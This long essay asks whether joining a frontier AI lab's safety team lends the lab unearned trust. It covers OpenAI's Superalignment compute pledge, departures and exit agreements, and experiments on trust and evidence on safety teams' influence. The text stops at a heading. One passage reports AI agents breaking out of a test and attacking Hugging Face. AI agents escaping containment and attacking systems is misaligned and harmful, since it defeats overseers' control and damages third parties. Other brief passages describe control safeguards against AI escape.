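# Whether joining a frontier AI lab's safety team lends the lab unearned legitimacy

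## What is the worry, and why did OpenAI's Superalignment team become the main example?

Frontier labs are companies that build the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each has a safety team, whose stated job is to reduce the risks of the company's models through research, testing or policy work. Some of those risks are ordinary, such as a chatbot helping a user write malware. Others are speculative and far larger. OpenAI has warned that an AI system much smarter than people could lead to human extinction.

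Critics of the labs worry that a safety team may also give its employer legitimacy, meaning that outsiders or possible recruits believe the lab is responsible enough to trust, join or leave alone. Some of that legitimacy may be deserved. It is unearned when people trust the lab more than its decisions justify, and critics think every researcher who joins the team adds a little more unearned legitimacy.

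### Safetywashing

Safetywashing is the usual name for using safety work or safety language to look responsible without being correspondingly safer. Scholl (2022) proposed the term, modelled on "greenwashing", in *Safetywashing*, a July post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. His example of greenwashing was a two-acre butterfly preserve in California. The oil company Chevron reportedly spends little on the land and many millions on advertisements about it, though Scholl took this claim from a book hostile to the company and warned that it might mislead. His AI example, which did not involve safety teams, was a start-up that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and described this as the safest route to general intelligence.

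A few months later, Lizka's Effective Altruism Forum post *Beware safety-washing* came closer to the worry discussed here. Her list of things a company might do included starting or growing a safety team and featuring it in the media while giving it little power. Neither writer coined the term. A commenter under Scholl's post remembered hearing it often among AI ethics researchers in 2018, though Scholl had searched for it before writing and found little. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) later used the term in a narrower technical sense, for benchmarks that developers present as measures of safety although the scores mostly track a model's general ability.

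People who use the word disagree about whether safetywashing has to be deliberate. In a thread on *evhub's Shortform*, the discussion page of the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, one participant held that intent is part of the definition, so "accidental safetywashing" makes no more sense than accidental first-degree murder. Another answered that most greenwashing involves no conscious scheming either. On that view, the sign of safetywashing is research whose errors consistently favour the employer, whatever the researchers believe about their motives. A third compared it to a scientist supplying a fig leaf of safety research for a tobacco company, who would be to blame even if he had sincerely talked himself into it. The broader definition, which doesn't require intent, is more useful here because a lab could be sincere in its safety announcements and still gain more trust than its conduct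 deserves.

A commenter under Lizka's post raised a practical objection to the word that applies whichever definition one picks. Anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, but there is no agreed measure of how safely a company is developing AI. The accusation can therefore be used to attack people who favour a different research approach. Lizka largely conceded this.

### The argument in four steps

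Set out in order, the case against joining runs like this:

1. A safety team makes the lab look responsible.
2. People act on that impression. Researchers take jobs there, investors and politicians relax, and some who would have campaigned against the lab leave it alone.
3. The lab's decisions do not change to match.
4. So whoever joins the team contributes to misplaced trust.

The worry assumes that people act on the good impression a safety team creates, and that the team doesn't change the lab's decisions. Both are factual claims that need testing, and the answers could differ between labs or from year to year. The impression does no harm if recruits and regulators ignore safety teams, and some of the trust is earned if the team does change what the lab decides. Critics often assert these points without much support. For example, one commenter under Lizka's post wrote that people worried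 about AI extinction had been far too placated by the existence of safety teams at the big companies, but offered no evidence for this.

The pattern has precedents outside AI. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes Meta, Google and Twitter hiring idealistic workers to build safeguards into their products in response to potential harms. Until 2024, there was no AI case that included a specific figure.

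### A fifth of the compute

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to follow human intent. It would focus on systems much smarter than the people supervising them. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they set themselves four years to solve the core technical problems. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, check it by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether their tests detected those models, and then run it at enormous scale.

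That plan needed compute, the computing power used for AI research and training, which a lab rations among its teams. OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying this was "not a small amount".

The pledge was narrower than most people remembered. OpenAI promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and although it called the new team its "chief basic research bet", it expected other teams to contribute. The pledge covered a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. Less than a year later, the law professor Peter Salib described it as 20 percent of the company's computing resources, dedicated to the team. Salib (2024),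 in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, also wrote that the team "was supposed to be evidence of OpenAI's sober approach" to the dangers. That is the first step of the critics' argument, and it came from an outsider who had taken the pledge at face value.

In May 2024, a half-dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team had received far less than a fifth through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets, but executives routinely turned the team's requests down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control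 a stronger one, but the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could mean 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or even 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

A lower figure appeared two years later in a long New Yorker investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published on April 6, 2026. Semafor covered it the same day in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the investigation's passages on Superalignment. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its actual share of the company's compute at 1% to 2%. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster with the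 worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

The gap between 1% or 2% and 20% doesn't show how far OpenAI fell short of its promise, because the percentages are of different totals. If OpenAI had tripled its compute by early 2024, a fifth of its 2023 compute would have been under 7% of the new total, and the share in any single year would have been smaller still if the company spread it over four years. Kahn's sources made the fairer comparison, against the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023, and all of them said the team never came close to getting 20% of it.

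On the loosest reading of the commitment, most of the compute could arrive in the fourth year, so OpenAI had not yet broken its word when it closed the team. That defence is hard to reconcile with the refused requests, and harder still with Murati's reported reply when Leike complained to her, that he should stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike also told Farrow and Marantz, "It was a pretty effective retention tool." If he was right, the announcement did influence OpenAI's own researchers, by encouraging them to stay.

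### The departures of May 2024

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour. The staff revolted, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute worsened after this, because Sutskever had been the only member with enough standing to win the argument. One source disagreed, saying the trouble had been there from the start. If the team was short of compute because it lost Sutskever in a boardroom fight, the case generalises less than if it never had the resources.

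Sutskever announced his departure on May 14, 2024. He made no complaint about safety and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability in every area) "that is both safe and beneficial". Leike resigned the same week and was blunter. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

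Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on May 17. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, report that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled to get enough compute. He thought much more of the company's effort should go into preparing for the next generations of models. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes his list of neglected subjects, which extended well beyond his own field to security, monitoring, confidentiality and societal impact. Newspapers picked up his line that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

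Leike closed his statement by telling the employees he was leaving behind that he believed they could bring about the cultural change OpenAI needed, and that he was counting on them. This was an appeal to inside influence, the hope that safety staff can change a lab's decisions. He did not tell safety researchers in the statement to avoid OpenAI, let alone frontier labs in general. Later that month he joined Anthropic, a rival frontier lab, to "continue the superalignment mission" with a new team, as Fortune (2024) reported. The new team took up much the same research, including the automation of alignment work.

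Leike's move also weakens an inference Salib had drawn a few days earlier. Salib wrote that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work on alignment, so people who took AI risk seriously would leave only if the company had abandoned its commitment to that work. That was reasonable on May 22, but Leike went on to trade OpenAI's models and chips for a competitor's, which is a much smaller sacrifice. His choice is evidence about OpenAI more than about safety teams.

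Staff kept leaving through the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He described "people sort of individually giving up" but said he could not speak for all of their reasons. Those who left included the cofounder John Schulman and several alignment researchers. OpenAI closed another team, AGI Readiness, that autumn, and the company's safety record came up again in trial testimony in 2026.

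### OpenAI's answer

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike the day after his posts. In their note, which *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims* reproduces in full, they cited the work that went into releasing GPT-4 safely and the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. Such frameworks are published rules for testing for certain dangers, and they commit the lab to a response if it finds them. Altman and Brockman wrote that there was no proven playbook for AGI, that close testing of real systems should guide them, and that they would accept later release dates if a model had not reached their safety bar. Altman separately agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do".

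The note fairly describes a different research philosophy, one that puts more weight on the models a company is about to ship and less on theories about models that do not exist yet. But as a reply to Leike, it leaves out the central issue, since it does not mention the 20%, or compute at all. OpenAI did not respond when Kahn asked for comment.

The better argument on OpenAI's side is that a separate safety team can create an us-versus-them feeling, and the people training the models may come to treat safety as another department's job. OpenAI said it was moving the Superalignment researchers into its wider research division, and Aaron Holmes of The Information found several AI safety experts who thought this sensible. Kokotajlo, by then a critic of the company, confirmed that some of the former team had moved to groups where they could work on similar projects. But Holmes also reported that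 the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman, and that the safety committee OpenAI set up that month consisted of Altman and three other board members.

Dispersal also makes the work hard for outsiders to follow. Tech Brew recounts that when The New Yorker asked in 2026 to interview researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

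### The exit agreements

The same week, Vox broke a second story, about why so few former employees had spoken out. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company. The ban lasted for life and covered even admitting that the agreement existed, according to the Vox report quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, risked losing their vested equity, shares in the company that they had already earned. That equity made up a large part of their pay and often amounted to millions of dollars, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*.

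Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Leaked documents soon made it difficult to believe that he had not known. According to Gizmodo, they showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. The company backed down on May 23. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that it released most former employees from the clauses, except where the promise not to disparage was mutual, and removed the language from future exit papers. In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements still kept them from raising concerns.

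These contracts matter to the argument about legitimacy because they gave former safety staff a large financial reason to keep quiet, and people who had just left a safety team were the best placed to report that it was losing its fights over resources. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity partly because they feared losing their equity. So before May 2024, the silence of former safety staff was very weak evidence that they had been content, and an outsider who trusted OpenAI because of that silence was relying on something OpenAI's own contracts encouraged.

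### How far the case reaches

Superalignment became the standard example because it had two things the general complaint had lacked: a numerical public promise and a team leader willing to say under his own name that the work had been short of resources. It shows that a lab can give safety work far fewer resources than it pledged, for most of a year, without the public finding out.

The team may still have done good. Its research programme continued after the team ended, partly at Anthropic. Kokotajlo, one of OpenAI's harshest critics, told Goldman that he had "probably made a positive difference" and did not regret joining, though he wished he had left sooner. Goldman also notes that some of the most effective ways of controlling today's chatbots came from researchers whose main interest was AGI safety.

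OpenAI's history also cannot stand in for that of other labs. Few labs have had the co-head of a safety team vote to fire the chief executive and lose. Anthropic has had a public resignation too, Jacob Coxon's in September 2026, which Stanciuc (2026) covered in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. But OpenAI's record cannot show whether Anthropic's safety staff get the compute and the hearing that Superalignment did not.

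## Does a safety team make a lab look more responsible than it is?

Critics say a safety team might win over groups such as recruits, regulators and the general public, but they have seldom measured the effect on any of them.

### Perceived and actual safety

Remmelt Ellen's 2024 forum post, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, makes the most developed version of the argument, giving four reasons to avoid safety jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The last is that looking serious about safety helps a lab recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers.

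In the comments, Ellen distinguished actual safety (how the technology affects people) from perceived safety (how safe people think it is). A lab needs money, staff and political permission from outsiders, who will restrict it only if they think it is unsafe. Ellen also believes that nobody can make such general AI systems safe while companies are scaling them up so quickly. If that is right, safety research at a lab does almost nothing for actual safety and mainly makes outsiders less inclined to restrict the lab.

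One commenter accepted that Ellen's conclusion follows from the premises but doubted the premises. Methods of controlling AI systems might work for long enough to get important safety work out of those systems, and people who worry about large risks might influence their colleagues in ways unrelated to research. The commenter added that Ellen's argument seems to imply it would be better for labs to invest less in safety, and that this conclusion needs much stronger support than Ellen had given it.

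The commenter also wasn't sure that safety work always improves a lab's image, since staff who monitor models for dangerous abilities could alarm outsiders with what they find. Ellen replied that this is good marketing too, because a company that needs a team to watch for dangerous abilities must be building something powerful. That reply makes the argument hard to test, because if reassuring work and alarming work both count as good publicity, no safety team could be evidence against it.

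Ellen's conclusion also depends on the trust being unearned. If a safety team persuaded its lab to delay a dangerous release, outsiders would be right to trust the lab more. Ellen rules this out by holding that actual safety at these labs can hardly improve. Anyone who disagrees would need to look at how a particular lab behaves before calling trust in it unearned.

Joe Rogero gave similar advice in 2025 for somewhat different reasons. When software engineers ask him whether to work at a frontier lab, he always says no. He objects mainly that the labs primarily produce research that brings superhuman AI closer, and that none of them is on track to align it. He argues that doing only safety work doesn't solve this, because most of the labs' safety work "enables or excuses continued scaling" and doesn't address the hard problems. He does credit Anthropic and DeepMind with landmark research.

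Rogero's case concerns legitimacy where he discusses "excuses," but he says little about who accepts them. Most of his argument would hold even if nobody accepted them, because it rests on the labs speeding up dangerous technology. One critic replied that Rogero had treated the controversial premise that labs will fail at alignment as common sense. The critic argued that anyone who gives the labs even a 20% chance of success should consider raising it to 20.01% an incredible accomplishment for one person.

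### Who responds, and how?

A commenter with experience inside a lab challenged the legitimacy worry under *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a LessWrong post by someone about to join a lab's safety team. The commenter argued that research on extinction risk is an inefficient way for a lab to gain goodwill, because most of the audiences it cares about find the subject "kind of weird and unrelatable" and other gestures take far fewer resources. The commenter thought safetywashing should be a much bigger worry for people who work on more ordinary harms or on sharing out AI's benefits.

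Another commenter agreed that the research is weird but pointed out that it impresses some people who matter. LessWrong's wider circle has some influence and includes skilled machine learning researchers whom the labs want to hire. Both commenters could be right, since work that doesn't interest most customers might still attract a few hundred people with rare skills.

The evidence for this effect is strongest among recruits. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, an interview about the New Yorker investigation, Marantz says that some of the scientists most capable of building advanced AI were also among the most frightened of it, so Altman recruited them by saying he was as scared as they were. Farrow calls the pitch "a really powerful recruiting tool", because OpenAI could not always match Google's pay but could offer people the chance to be the good guys. Sutskever turned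 down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI.

That was OpenAI's founding pitch, years before Superalignment, and it relied on the company's nonprofit status as well as on safety. It shows that a reputation for responsibility can attract scarce talent, but not how much of that reputation comes from a safety team. Labs may also need the reputation less now, since the LessWrong post says that many more people want to join their safety teams than they can hire. One commenter thought the main attractions were money and status. The post's author was taking the job despite listing safetywashing among the drawbacks and warning that it might be hard to notice from the inside.

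The AI safety community can lend its good reputation to a lab. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, lists lab jobs on its job board. Ellen complained that it called these jobs "handpicked" for tackling the world's most pressing problems, although some were in areas like IT support and prompt engineering. She also said many readers would click through without seeing its warnings about the labs. A commenter asked whether the listings gave the labs a halo effect, as brand partnerships do. 80,000 Hours replied to Ellen that working at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some of its readers. It had removed one of the listings she flagged.

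The broadest statement of the worry came in a later dispute over whether the board should list OpenAI at all. One participant argued that anybody who works at OpenAI gives "some legitimacy to the org as a whole", including to the dangerous work done elsewhere in the company, so a safety researcher has to do enough good to offset that harm. The participant did not estimate how large the harm was, and most of the thread was about whether the safety roles were real. One person gave an advertised OpenAI safety role about a 25% chance of doing more existential good than harm. Another answered that OpenAI's recent papers obviously counted as attempts at safety research, and that people hired to do such work had generally been allowed to do it.

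During the dispute, this community also withdrew its trust in OpenAI, with participants citing the departures, the board's failed attempt to remove Altman and the threats to employees' equity. One of OpenAI's harshest critics in the thread was less certain about Anthropic, which had shown none of these warning signs, but added that nobody had known about most of the signs at OpenAI a year earlier. So even the outsiders who watch the labs most closely can be slow to learn that their trust is misplaced.

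There is evidence that regulators value safety staff, but much less that safety staff make regulators relax. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies on the promises they made to the US government in 2023, including "empowering trust and safety teams". Such teams mostly deal with abuse of a company's products, so the promise had little to do with extinction risk. It does suggest that officials thought well-supported safety staff were worth asking for.

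Safety assurances can also expose a lab to lawsuits. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack in which its AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, and alleges that these statements were "misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the public". The state does not claim that having a safety team misled anyone. The lawsuit also followed a serious incident, so it is weak evidence of how much regulators trust a lab before anything goes wrong.

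The evidence on investors and customers is thinner. Farrow says that Altman used the same fears to raise money, telling Elon Musk, an early backer, that AI could destroy humanity and that OpenAI had to put safety first. But Musk was funding a nonprofit. Ellen's own post mentions a pitch to commercial investors in which Anthropic promised a model ten times more capable, which doesn't appeal to caution. *Trust in AI* (2024), a research review, warns that users who think a company is only pretending to follow ethical guidelines may trust it less. If so, safetywashing would work on customers only until they noticed it.

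There is little sign that safety teams have reassured the public. Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024) reports a poll in which OpenAI's overall score fell 5.8 points in the year to May 2024, one of the biggest drops on the list. OpenAI's Superalignment team existed for most of that year, though the score might have fallen further without it.

Advertising about safety may even backfire. Anthropic ran a television advertisement that showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI could be trusted. Fortune (2026) argued that a general audience came away with the idea that every AI company, including Anthropic, was bringing on a dystopia. Rogero himself says that the American public largely supports regulating AI, which seems to conflict with the idea that the labs' safety work has made the public complacent.

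### What experiments show

No survey or experiment found so far tests whether a safety team makes people trust an AI company more. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes a survey that asked people whether they trusted the makers of large language models to put safety over profits, but the survey didn't measure how a safety team affects that trust.

In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) asked 600 people in Singapore to grade imaginary AI companies that differed in five respects, and analysed 27 grades from each person. Companies that fully explained how their technology worked scored 1.8 points higher than those that explained nothing. Companies that had a vision of the technology's benefits to society and listened to customers' feedback scored 1.5 points higher than those that did neither. Companies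 that followed national or international standards scored about half a point higher than those that followed only their own.

A safety team is an internal arrangement, so the last result is weak evidence that people would give it less credit than they give outside oversight. It doesn't show that they would give it none, because Prissé and colleagues did not include a company with no standards at all. The participants had only the descriptions and could not check them, roughly like members of the public reading a lab's announcements.

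Research on workplace discrimination offers the closest test of whether an internal programme can make a company look better than it is. *Presumed Fair* (Kaiser, Major and colleagues, 2013) examined whether diversity programmes lead people to presume a company is fair even when its record suggests otherwise. In the first experiment, 243 white American adults read about an invented investment company. Some saw its diversity statement and others saw a similarly worded mission statement. Some also saw promotion rates, which were either equal (25% for both white and minority staff) or unequal (28% for white staff and 10% for minority staff). Everyone then read a news story about a Black broker suing the company for discrimination.

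On a seven-point scale of fairness to minorities, people rated the company 4.63 on average with the diversity statement and 4.33 without it, a small effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The promotion record mattered far more, with average ratings of 5.25 when promotions were equal and 3.88 when they were not. When the groups were analyzed separately, the statement made a statistically significant difference only for people who had seen no promotion figures. Outsiders judging an AI lab are mostly in that position, because there is no agreed measure of safety.

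Later experiments in the series found larger effects, but their samples were small, and effects detected in small samples tend to be exaggerated. In one, 66 white men read about a company whose managers had to take a course called either "Fostering Women's Success" or "Fostering Employee Success". They then saw the company shortlist seven men and three women from a pool of men and women with identical qualifications. Men who had read about the women's course rated the company as fairer to women (5.65 against 5.05) and were less willing to side with women who sued it. Both groups remembered the shortlist equally well, so reading about the women's course seems to have affected how the men judged the facts rather than which facts they took in.

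Kaiser and colleagues also found, in an experiment with 150 white adults, that those who had read a diversity statement considered the Black broker's claim less valid and liked him less. If safety teams have a similar effect, a lab's safety team would make people more sceptical of former employees who accuse the lab of recklessness. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The comparison is limited because Kaiser and colleagues studied white people and men judging harm to others, whereas an AI catastrophe could also harm the person judging. That difference may matter less than it seems, because *It's fair for us* (Brady, Kaiser and colleagues) found in three similar experiments that diversity programmes made women less likely to detect sexism too. However, *Show Don't Tell* (Wilton, Bell and colleagues, 2020) studied ethnic minorities' suspicions that an employer was exaggerating its diversity.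 Across four studies with 871 participants, evidence about the employer affected those suspicions, but its stated claims did not.

The participants in these experiments also gave quick opinions about companies they had no dealings with. A regulator has more time and can demand documents. But Kaiser and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,000 federal civil rights decisions over 35 years, which found that judges increasingly treated having a diversity programme as evidence that a company was obeying the law, without asking whether the programme worked.

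## Do safety teams change what labs decide?

The third step of the case against joining is that a lab's decisions do not change to match the trust its safety team brings.

### What would count as influence

A convincing example of inside influence would be a decision that slowed the lab down or cost it money, such as postponing a launch. Safety staff would have asked for the decision, and the lab probably wouldn't have made it without them.

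The cost matters because many safety measures also help a lab sell its products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, helps developers control models, and many researchers regard it as an alignment technique. But it also makes models more useful, so a lab would want it even if nobody there worried about safety. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) notes that the technique has arguably sped up the whole field.

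A safety team can publish a method that other labs and universities use even if its own employer ignores it. OpenAI's Superalignment team published research while it was short of compute. The chance to publish useful research may be a good reason to join a team, but it gives outsiders no reason to trust the lab's own launches.

### Ten people with a small budget

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who works on safety techniques at Redwood Research, describes how a very small team might matter even at a careless company. He imagines a lab in a great hurry that pays lip service to AI risk, where ten employees take seriously the danger that its models are misaligned. They have little political capital, so they have to make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them.

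Their measures therefore have to use few resources. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's compute. The measures also have to be very easy for everyone else to follow, because the company will drop anything that makes another team's work harder. The ten can still build something complicated if only they have to deal with it.

Within those limits they could gather concrete evidence of danger, install safeguards that make it harder for an AI to escape the company's control, or do alignment research. People outside the company could help by designing safeguards that work on a small budget. Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk, but that it would remain far above the level a really cautious developer would want. He puts that level at less than a 1% chance of the developer's AIs escaping in the first year of use.

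Several commenters thought Shlegeris had overestimated how much compute the team would get. The person who had persuaded him to go as high as 3% defended the figure, arguing that ten people in a research staff of about a thousand might expect 1% but could get more because some of their requests would be obviously reasonable. A commenter with experience at Google guessed 0.3%, since the company would value their work less than other researchers', but thought that would be enough to do something useful. People close to Superalignment later reported that it got 1% to 2%, which is also below Shlegeris's figure, even though that team had a cofounder in charge and the backing of a public promise.

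The commenter from Google raised a more serious objection, that "approximately zero useful things" can be done without affecting everybody else's workflow, because large production systems have too many constraints. The commenter later allowed one possible exception, checking the company's internal use of AI after the fact, especially if the checks also produced analysis the company wanted. Others pointed out that information moves poorly between the parts of a big company, so the ten might have to ask each risky project to audit itself. The company might also decide that people worried about misalignment are troublesome and stop hiring them.

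There was more agreement that the choice of people matters. Two commenters thought ten safety researchers picked at random would probably accomplish little, and a defender of the idea accepted that some of the ten would need unusual political skill.

The ten people Shlegeris describes would not meet the test for inside influence even if they succeeded, because their strategy is to avoid asking the company for much. The critics' argument overlooks this possibility that a lab could become safer without its leaders changing any decisions. But the possibility adds little support to the lab's claim to be trusted. Shlegeris calls a developer like this one unreasonable and incompetent at safety, and an outsider who knew only that it had a safety team could easily think better of it.

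### What a safety-minded lab might do

Holden Karnofsky makes a more ambitious case about labs whose leaders do care. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said a company at the frontier can reduce risk in ways that others can't. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic's success, since he joined the company in 2025 and his wife is its president and a cofounder.

It can develop safety measures that are cheap enough for competitors to copy. It can attract staff by behaving responsibly, which pressures rivals to behave better. And because it has the most powerful models, it can study them and tell the world what they can do. His examples of practical measures include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which make it much harder to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

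Critics answer that Anthropic's competing at the frontier encourages the race that makes AI dangerous. Karnofsky disagrees because he thinks too many of the other companies don't believe in the risks or don't mind taking them, and so would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down. He expects AI progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries left the industry. Nobody can check that prediction, and it is convenient for an Anthropic employee, but it doesn't depend on Anthropic being unusually virtuous.

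Karnofsky's best evidence that companies will adopt cheap reforms comes from campaigns for cage-free eggs. He used to run Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded campaigners to ask grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. Companies often agreed quickly, sometimes after a handful of protesters turned up, and he guessed that they had kept perhaps half of the pledges or more. He considers this Open Philanthropy's most successful programme. He accepts that such reforms only improve a bad situation, and that getting the risk from AI really low would take government policy.

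But campaigners from outside the companies won the cage-free pledges. Their success suggests that a business will accept a cheap reform when refusing would embarrass it, which supports outside pressure at least as much as it supports safety teams. Most of Karnofsky's case also concerns what Anthropic can get other labs to do. He says less about whether Anthropic's safety staff can get Anthropic to do something its executives would rather not do.

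### Frameworks and a cancelled launch

Safety frameworks are the usual example of one lab's caution spreading to others. Anthropic created its responsible scaling policy in the summer of 2023, and over the following year OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced similar frameworks. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's policy "seems to have influenced" both of them. The timing fits that explanation, but it would also fit if all three companies were responding to the same worries among governments and the public.

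A lab also gives up little by publishing a framework unless a model later fails a test and the lab holds it back. In the comments on *Ten people on the inside*, a former OpenAI employee wrote that many of the policies safety people push for, including some the commenter had pushed for, were "mostly kayfabe", a wrestling term for keeping up a staged performance. The commenter meant that these policies had value as signals but did little directly. Better security was one of the few changes the commenter really wanted from OpenAI.

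In a more substantial example, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in the week of October 3, 2026, because the model had failed the company's safety tests, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) mentions that OpenAI was also pausing training at about that time.

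Cancelling a launch costs a company money and gives its competitors time, so a decision to cancel could show that safety staff have influence. They presumably contributed to the tests, without which OpenAI would have had no failure to act on. But OpenAI was under so much scrutiny that it might have held back a model with bad results even if nobody on its staff had argued for doing so. Public attention to AI risk had surged since Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 9 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the industry to slow down, and Altman had backed him.

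It is also not entirely clear who was left to do such testing. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, OpenAI was still running safety tests that autumn and acting on at least one result. Once a lab has built testing into its launches, it may continue testing even if the people who argued for it are reorganised.

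### The trial testimony

Some of the evidence that safety teams have little influence over labs' decisions comes from sworn testimony. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming they had abandoned the company's charitable mission to enrich themselves, and the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. On the eighth day, his lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. The team studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and was particularly worried that a few companies could end up controlling a disproportionate share of AI's power.

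Campbell testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products while she worked there. After Altman's return in November 2023, she was concerned that the new board members had less safety experience than their predecessors. Late in 2024 the company told her it was dissolving her team. Members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do, so she left. She told the court that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission if nobody did such work, according to Piedmont Exedra.

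OpenAI's side answered the complaint about products by arguing that advanced AI takes huge amounts of compute, which commercial deals such as those with Microsoft supply. Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that commercial AI products need that much computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

Her testimony helped a plaintiff who owned a competing lab, xAI, but she had already given her reasons for leaving when she left, before the trial. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reported that they included the end of the team and the departure of her colleague Miles Brundage. Brundage, the company's senior adviser on AGI readiness, had said he thought he could be more effective outside the company.

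A lab that closes a team over its members' objections is evidently not deferring to them, but the team may still have changed earlier decisions. Campbell's evidence, as reported, was more about the loss of the work than about particular decisions the team had disputed.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. If so, safety reviewers had no chance to influence that launch. Molo put this to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, and Schizer said no board should tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was assuming that Molo's account was true, so his answer isn't evidence for it. Altman, who faced several accusations of dishonesty at the trial, testified that he had never meant to deceive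 the board.

OpenAI's strongest witness on safety was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had joined its board in August 2024. KTVU's *Live updates* quotes him as saying, "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety." He said that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, including people who train models to answer appropriately and people who monitor how customers use them. That is twenty times as many as in Shlegeris's scenario, and it means that it is wrong to picture OpenAI as having no safety staff left after 2024. But critics say a lab can point to the number of safety employees it has without giving them any power. Kolter's impression of OpenAI's priorities carries more weight than the headcount because a board member can see disputes that outsiders can't, although he was speaking for a company he helps govern.

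On May 18 the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Neither had to rule on whether OpenAI had neglected safety.

### The man who wrote the safety reports

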